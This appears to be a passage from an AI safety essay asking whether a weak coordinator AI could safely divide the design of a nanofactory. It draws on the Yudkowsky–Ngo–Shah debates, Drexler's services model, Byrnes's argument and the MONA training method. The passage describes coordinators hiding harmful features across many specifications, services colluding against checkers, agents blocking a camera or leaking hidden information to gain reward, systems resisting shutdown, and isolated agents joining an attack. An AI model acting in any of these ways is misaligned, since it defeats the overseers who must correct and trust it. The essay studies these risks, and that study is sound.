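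Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. By their measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, because nobody checked the results before combining them. A central coordinator that checked the results first reduced this to 4.4 times. This is a good reason to have a coordinator, but how capable it has to be depends on what it must check. For example, checking the microscope's lens took much less understanding than predicting the heat problem would have.

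They also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This matters little for the plan, since nobody would divide a task that one safe worker could usually do alone. The exact threshold is also somewhat uncertain, because their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which arrangement would work best, and was right for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing.

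Adding agents eventually gets less efficient too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application development, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and more as the group grew beyond that. Cursor's hundreds of agents show that larger groups can still get work done, but if a plan needs a million workers, we can't assume they will use only a million times as many tokens as one.

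### An experiment with weak workers

The closest test of weak workers in these experiments was a version of the Conductor that could use only the four open models. When both were limited to short answers and little reasoning, it did almost 10% better than Claude Sonnet 4. That is encouraging, because none of the workers was a leading model. But each was about four times as large as the coordinator and could try to answer the whole question by itself. The problems were also short enough to finish in five steps, whereas a design for a new kind of machine might take millions, and nobody would know the answer beforehand.

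A better test would give every coordinator the same weak workers, vary only the coordinator's strength, and use design tasks that nobody has divided before. Researchers could generate these tasks with a program that creates a simulated world with its own rules for how parts heat, push and block each other. The task would be to design a machine of sixty parts that lifts a load without jamming or overheating. Each task would have new rules, so a model couldn't reuse a division from its training. The researchers would know the rules and could set how many other parts each part affects.

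The workers would be copies of one small model. Each would see only its own instructions and the part it had to design. Before the main experiment, the researchers would check that a worker can usually design a part from a good specification, but can't design the whole machine even in a thousand attempts. Otherwise a success might be due to the workers, as it may have been in TRINITY.

For coordinators, the researchers could take five models of increasing strength from one developer and give them all the same training on easier machines. Each model would also try to design the machines alone, with the same total amount of computation. This second part is essential, because the capability premise compares a coordinator with a direct solver. The important result would be the difference between the weakest model that can design the machine alone and the weakest that can coordinate its design.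 With invented numbers, the success rates might look like this:

| Model | Working alone | Coordinating, if the premise is true | Coordinating, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 0% | 5% | 55% |
| Third | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Fourth | 60% | 65% | 90% |
| Strongest | 90% | 90% | 95% |

If the premise is true, a model has to be nearly strong enough to design the machine alone before it can coordinate the work. Otherwise, a much weaker model will do. The second model in the table never designs a working machine alone, but it succeeds more than half the time with the workers' help.

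A strong coordinator could cheat, perhaps without anyone noticing, by designing the parts itself and dictating the designs to the workers. To detect this, the researchers could replace the workers with a simple program that only copies the dimensions and materials stated in the instructions. If the machines still worked, the coordinator would have done the designing, and the researchers could learn nothing about divided work from its success.

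A weak coordinator might succeed by trying thousands of machines in the simulator, which doesn't carry over to real engineering. The researchers should therefore limit the number of complete machines the coordinator can test, to ten in some runs and a thousand in others. A coordinator that needed a thousand tests could still be useful for software, but probably not for a nanofactory, where tests would be much slower.

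The experiment would be large but feasible. Five models, each working alone and as a coordinator, with thirty machines at each of four levels of coupling, would require 1,200 runs for each limit on testing. With thirty machines, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about nine points. That is enough precision to distinguish 10% from 80%, as in the third row of the table, but not 60% from 65%.

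A nanofactory would have far more than 60 parts. The researchers could repeat the test with 20, 60 and 180 parts to see how the advantage of coordinating changes with size. Suppose the fourth model can design machines of all three sizes alone. If coordinating the design takes the second model for 20 parts, the third for 60 and the fourth for 180, the advantage disappears as the machines grow, and the capability premise might be true of a nanofactory even though it is false of small machines. If the second model can coordinate all three sizes, the premise would look much less likely to be true of a nanofactory.

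An invented world also makes the task harder in one way, because nobody can use what they know of chemistry or mechanics. Real engineers could use some of that knowledge, so the experiment might exaggerate how capable a coordinator has to be. The researchers could measure this by giving some coordinators a short textbook on the invented rules.

They could also have human engineers coordinate some of the machines, with enough time to understand each decision. If the engineers did as well as the strongest model, people could probably coordinate real machines of similar size and coupling, given the same weak workers. If the engineers failed on machines that only the strongest models could coordinate, that would be direct evidence for the capability premise.

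## Whether a capable coordinator must be dangerous

If researchers ran the experiment and found that only a model strong enough to design the machine alone could coordinate its design, the capability premise would look true, at least for machines of that kind. The relocation claim would still depend on the danger premise, that an optimizer this powerful is dangerous by default. Yudkowsky accepts this premise partly because he thinks the work itself is consequentialist, whatever system does it. Ngo looked for an exception and described a system that plans very well but isn't trying to change anything in the real world.

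### A planner for imaginary situations

On the second day of their conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. The user describes a situation that nobody is in. The plan would work if someone were in it, so in that sense it is consequentialist. Ngo thought this planner still differed from an agent that is trying to achieve something in its own surroundings.

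Developers could describe an imaginary laboratory with imaginary workers to the coordinator, and ask it how to divide the design of a nanofactory among them. They could describe the chemistry and equipment accurately but leave out the real people, computers and internet connection. They would then divide the real project the same way.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible to describe, and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Training might not produce it, because a system that learned on imaginary problems could still end up with goals in the real world. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it didn't produce people who explicitly try to leave as many as possible. A plan that would kill its imaginary operators might also kill real ones. He also pointed out that if someone described the real world to the planner, it would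 become the dangerous consequentialist he had been warning about, even though nothing inside it had changed.

Soares suggested that some readers would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans, while the system people fear carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted this but replied that a single line of code could remove the difference.

Careful developers could leave out the one line of code that would make the coordinator dangerous, but they would have strong reasons to add it, because having people copy every decision by hand would soon delay the whole project. The coordinator also has to revise its plans when parts fail, so the developers would have to keep telling it what happened in the real laboratory. After a few hundred reports, the imaginary laboratory would closely resemble the real one. Ngo's idea is therefore more promising for a single large decision, such as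 the first division of the task, than for managing the daily work.

Ngo also asked whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who carry out its plans. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. The share would be safe only if it were too small for the system to finish the thought. If a coordinator did the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking, 1% would be ten years.

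Ngo then proposed measuring how much extra reward a nanoengineering system would get from modelling people, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If it would get almost none, training might never produce the ability to manipulate anyone. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can arise even where nothing rewards them. Our ancestors got no benefit from nuclear power plants, but the genes that helped them chip handaxes and outwit each other also led to people who build nuclear power plants.

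A coordinator does worse on Ngo's measure than a system that designs the machine alone. It has to predict how a worker will read an ambiguous instruction, notice when a report is misleading, and convince its supervisors that an interface needs to change. Each of these tasks would directly reward it for understanding other minds. In this respect, dividing the design task could make the project's most capable system more dangerous than a direct solver that reasons only about molecules.

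### Shah's two replies

In his emails with Yudkowsky, Shah strongly agreed that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning, and that this is a major danger. But they disagreed about how soon it leads to disaster, and Shah gave two reasons for being more hopeful.

One argument was that limits such as Ngo's can help without solving the problem, because they raise the level of intelligence at which disaster follows. If a system only states plans, for example, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that such limits would keep working up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act.

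So the plan works only if the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires is below the level at which disaster starts. Yudkowsky doubts this. He told Shah that having an AI produce plans without executing them is no significant improvement if the plans let people do something powerful enough to save the world, and that an AI whose plans are weaker than that is about as useful as a rock. On this view, a limit that makes disaster harder also makes the pivotal act harder. Neither Yudkowsky nor Shah tried to measure either level.

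Dividing the work could help Shah's case, because a coordinator has to spell out its plan in pieces that limited workers can follow and supervisors can also read. But supervisors, like workers, can follow an instruction without knowing what it is for. If the coordinator issued ten thousand specifications, it could spread a harmful feature over fifty of them, each of which would look like an ordinary engineering choice. The limit would raise the level at which disaster follows only to the extent that people could understand how the pieces work together.

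Shah also replied that consequentialist reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the goal would be good enough to avoid catastrophe, even if developers put little effort into alignment. The microscope's lead engineer also predicts obstacles and finds ways around them, but this doesn't frighten anyone because her goal is to make a microscope.

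Yudkowsky's argument about the work concerns how strong the search must be, not what the search is for, so it doesn't settle whether a capable coordinator must be dangerous. To get from a strong search to a dangerous one, his side needs a separate argument about training. A 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, provides one for AI that can do novel science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. People can describe such a task only by its outcome, since they don't know the steps, and the obstacles are too varied for anyone to memorise solutions beforehand. So an AI that succeeds must be able to work out new strategies for reaching outcomes. But developers train it on its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

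For instance, a coordinator that always delivers good designs in training might be trying to produce good designs, to win its supervisors' approval, or to get more computers for the next project. Its supervisors couldn't tell which until it found a way to get approval or computers without a good design. The report adds that doing new science means learning new facts and skills, so the coordinator may find one long after training, when it knows far more.

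This is a good reason not to assume that the goal will be harmless. It doesn't show how likely a harmful goal is, because some of the goals that fit the behaviour may be much easier to learn than others, so we can't get a probability by counting them. The report claims only that current methods are unlikely to produce a powerful AI with good goals, not that building one is impossible. The danger premise is therefore a claim about how developers train the coordinator, and different training might make it false.

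### Plans or agents

Some people believe that a powerful planner is dangerous even if it has no goals. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, presents this view as a partly fictionalised conversation with Wentworth, who imagines ranking every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work. He thinks most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. This is true before any agent chooses or does anything, so even an honest adviser that only read out the top plan could cause a disaster.

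Ngo answered in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it fails for chess, which programs already play safely at that level, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer or solving alignment should be more like that than like chess. One reply was that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold.

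Restricting a system's output may matter more for safety than giving it an easy task. Another commenter compared two systems for curing cancer. The first can only specify a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient. In principle the mixture could contain tiny robots that seize power and do medical research, but that would be an extremely complicated solution, and a search would be far more likely to find an ordinary drug, or a poison that kills the patient along with the cancer. The second system writes a program that runs on a server. It has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone, so seizing power is a much smaller further step.

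By this reasoning, a coordinator that can only fill in a table of dimensions, temperatures and tolerances is safer than one that writes free instructions to agents with internet access. The coordinators that NVIDIA and Sakana AI trained are mostly of the second kind, which makes them more useful. The commenter also expected economic pressure to favor that kind. A table would also be a poor way to ask a worker for an experiment that the table's designers hadn't thought of.

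Soares gave a different reason why a useful planner can't just hand over a plan. If a project needs twenty experiments in a row and each can have ten results, a planner writing a complete plan would have to work out in advance what to conclude from each of 10²⁰ possible histories. Writing "do the experiment and think about the result" is much easier, but then the plan relies on something that can think. According to Soares, a planner asked for a plan for a hard project can find none, run out of time or memory, propose a plan that relies on a reasoner, or ask for new observations and give only the next step. The first two outcomes are useless. In the third, people have to align the reasoner, and in the fourth, they have to align the planner.

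A coordinator that revises its specifications after every test gives only the next step, so calling it an adviser wouldn't make it safer. In some projects, though, people could do the thinking between steps if they had enough time. Soares also allowed that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy.

The commenters also disagreed about whether people could screen out bad plans. Suppose a checker approves every good plan and wrongly approves one bad plan in a million. If one plan in a hundred is good, only about one approved plan in 10,000 will be bad. If one plan in ten billion is good, the checker will approve about 10,000 bad plans for every good one. A second checker that made independent mistakes at the same rate would reduce that to one bad plan for every hundred good ones. But one commenter pointed out that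 checks tend not to be independent; for example, two reviewers who both forget about heat will approve the same faulty microscope.

Another commenter doubted that powerful planners must pursue one fixed goal. Someone who spends five minutes cleaning a kitchen has the same goal throughout, but someone who spends a year looking for a new job may want something quite different by the end. If supervisors kept updating a coordinator's goal, it might never push a badly chosen goal to its extreme. But a capable planner could foresee an update that would interfere with its present goal and try to prevent it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that letting people correct or switch off a system generally goes against the structure of things that are good at optimization. Updating the goal would therefore help only if the coordinator doesn't try to protect its current one, which again depends on training.

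### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the assumption that there has to be one planner with one goal. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually treat it as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that came from idealised models of human decision-making. He proposed separate services instead, none of which would run the whole system. A very capable planning service could propose several designs, other services could criticise them, and people could choose among them.

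One worry is that the services might secretly work together. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of the 2019 report, Drexler looks for conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish superintelligent systems. He concludes that people can readily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions.

Using more checkers might make it harder for a coordinator to hide a flaw in a design. If each checker has a 10% chance of reporting the flaw and they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 12% with twenty checkers (0.9²⁰) and about 0.5% with fifty. But if the checkers are all copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance stays at 90% however many there are.

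When Drexler made the case again in 2022, Yudkowsky objected in the comments that very intelligent systems would not decide independently. If twenty of them could all do better by cooperating, each could predict the others' choices and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't join the arrangement, he argued, because they couldn't predict the systems well enough. Drexler replied that such a general argument about smart entities wasn't enough to dismiss a promising approach. He also thought Yudkowsky was treating intelligence as a kind of being. Drexler saw it as a property that a system for answering questions or designing parts can have without being an agent.

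Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but again asked what anyone would do with them. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky calls weak could be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and looking for weaknesses in plans, as long as each task had limited time and resources. He said people could use them to build strong defences before anyone had a more dangerous AI. Yudkowsky said he would rather have one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He thought AIs designed to catch each other's deceptions would be more dangerous, because they would have to think about deception.

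Yudkowsky and Drexler both have a point, but about different parts of a project. Yudkowsky's alarm would suit a worker that checks the strength of a gear, since that worker doesn't need to know that other AIs exist, but it wouldn't suit the coordinator, which has to think about its workers. Drexler's checkers could still watch the coordinator, provided they were different enough from it and from each other. That is harder to arrange than it seemed in 2019, because developers now usually build many services from the same few large models. A later critic of Drexler's report thought the report had neglected this.

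Even keeping the services apart can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other and that many had joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Developers who rely on keeping workers separate therefore have to show that the separation is effective.

Another commenter suggested limiting what a clever component can affect. Branch and bound, a search method, divides the possible designs into groups and discards a group once it has proved that nothing in it can beat the best design found so far. A very capable AI could suggest which group to examine next, and bad suggestions would slow the search without making the answer wrong. A coordinator in this position would have little opportunity to do harm. But the proof applies only to the mathematical description of the machine, which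 somebody has to write. If that description omits heat, the method will prove that a microscope that blurs is the best possible design.

### Learning which thoughts are useful

Byrnes doubts that a system without goals could do the hardest part of the coordinator's job, which is inventing new concepts. He compares inventing concepts to winning a video game, because both involve many possible moves, and each move changes which ones are available later. In research, a move might be to look for an analogy or to check whether a pattern holds more widely. Some early hints suggest whether a move was wise, but often nobody knows until much later. He concludes that the only reliable way to succeed is to try things and learn from experience which work.

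For an AI, this means reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, here its own thoughts, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Byrnes imagines a system that learns to help someone invent microscopes. It might notice a possible connection between lenses and a branch of mathematics, and set itself the temporary goal of understanding that mathematics. It would reread a textbook because it expected that to help. It would also learn which of its habits of thought tend to be useful. So it would have subgoals, plans and some knowledge of how it thinks, even though its designers only wanted better concepts.

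Byrnes expects that such a system would, by default, work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it understand the subject, and then find a way to do it. A system that took only internal actions, such as reading an article on boron chemistry, would not be worrying, but this one might also seize more computing power to understand the chemistry better. Byrnes knows of no way to build a powerful AI agent that would definitely never do this.

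The first half of his argument has held up fairly well. Developers now train language models to produce long chains of reasoning and reward them when the final answer is right, which is close to what he described. The second half is less certain. A system that has learned to set itself mathematical subgoals may never have had a chance to gain computing power, so it may not have learned to try. But a coordinator that assigns computers and workers would get such chances every day, and would often earn more reward by taking them.

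### Rewarding steps instead of results

In its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought argued for process-based training, which rewards approved steps. A coordinator trained this way would get no extra reward if the finished microscope produced sharp images, so training would be less likely to teach it tricks that make a bad result look good.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind that included Shah, turned a similar idea into an algorithm called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the total of present and future rewards:

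rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes all the later terms and adds the supervisor's opinion of the action:

rₜ + approvalₜ

The supervisor can consider an action's long-term effects when judging whether it is a good idea. But the system never gets a reward for the later success of an earlier action.

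Suppose a coordinator chooses a test for a part, then has a worker make the part, and earns one point if the part passes. Parts pass a strict test 60% of the time and a lax one 95% of the time. Ordinary training would teach the coordinator to choose the lax test. Under MONA, its choice of test earns only the supervisor's approval, say 0.8 for the strict test and 0.3 for the lax one, so it learns to choose the strict test. The supervisor only has to see that the lax test looks worse, and doesn't have to know that it is part of a trick.

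Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. In another, a language model reviewed loan applications in two steps and could earn more reward by secretly passing on information that it should have ignored. In the third, an agent on a simple grid pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera and could earn extra reward by blocking the camera. Ordinary training led to cheating in all three. MONA prevented it, even though the supervisor couldn't detect the cheating and had no information that ordinary training lacked.

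These results are encouraging because the cheating is the kind people fear from a coordinator. Bun's agents did something similar when they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. However, both experiments with language models had only two steps, and a coordinator may make thousands of decisions. MONA is also meant to stop tricks that need several steps, so it can't prevent a trick that fits into one. If the coordinator writes a complete specification in a single step, it can still search for a specification that wins approval without deserving it.

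The method also limits performance. Suppose a third test looks odd but leads to much better microscopes, and the supervisor gives it an approval of 0.5. Ordinary training with an accurate measure of the final microscope could reveal how good the test is. A coordinator trained with MONA would keep choosing the strict test until the supervisor learned that the third one was better. The coordinator can become faster and more consistent than its supervisors, but it can't easily learn strategies whose value they fail to see.

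Byrnes's argument suggests that this drawback would be greatest on the tasks that most need a capable coordinator. Nobody could have approved each of Shannon's thoughts on the way to information entropy, because nobody knew where they were leading. A supervisor could perhaps have approved a month spent looking for a way to measure information, and judged the result at the end. But an AI system given that month would be free to set subgoals and gather resources. Shorter steps would limit this freedom but also leave less time for invention, so developers would have to find a length that allows enough invention without too much freedom. Nobody has tried to find one for a task as hard as Shannon's.

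### Whether competition would favour outcomes

If coordinators trained on outcomes work better, careful developers may lose to careless ones. Current practice supports this concern. NVIDIA and Sakana AI trained all three of their coordinators on whether the final answers were right, because that is simple to measure and works. A commenter on Drexler's 2022 argument agreed that limited systems could be powerful enough, but expected less careful researchers to find a single, more general system first.

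Outcome-based training has commercial weaknesses, though. Customers don't want a coordinator that sets itself lax tests and passes them, so developers have reasons to prevent cheating even if they aren't worried about extinction. Outcome-based training also needs many measured outcomes. Software projects have plenty, because a test takes seconds. A nanofactory project would have none at the start, and each might take months to obtain, so expert approval could be the better training signal at first, unless skill learned on software projects transferred to machines.

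Byrnes assumes that people will eventually build dangerous systems trained on outcomes, so for him the important question is whether a safer system could first do something that prevents the disaster. He thought there might be such a plan but couldn't think of one. If there is one, a careful developer has to stay ahead only long enough to carry it out, so the safer system can be slower as long as it finishes within that lead. Suppose a coordinator trained on outcomes could finish the design in eight months, and one trained on approval would need twelve. A developer with a two-year lead could use either. With a lead of ten months, only the coordinator trained on outcomes would finish in time, and with three months, neither would.
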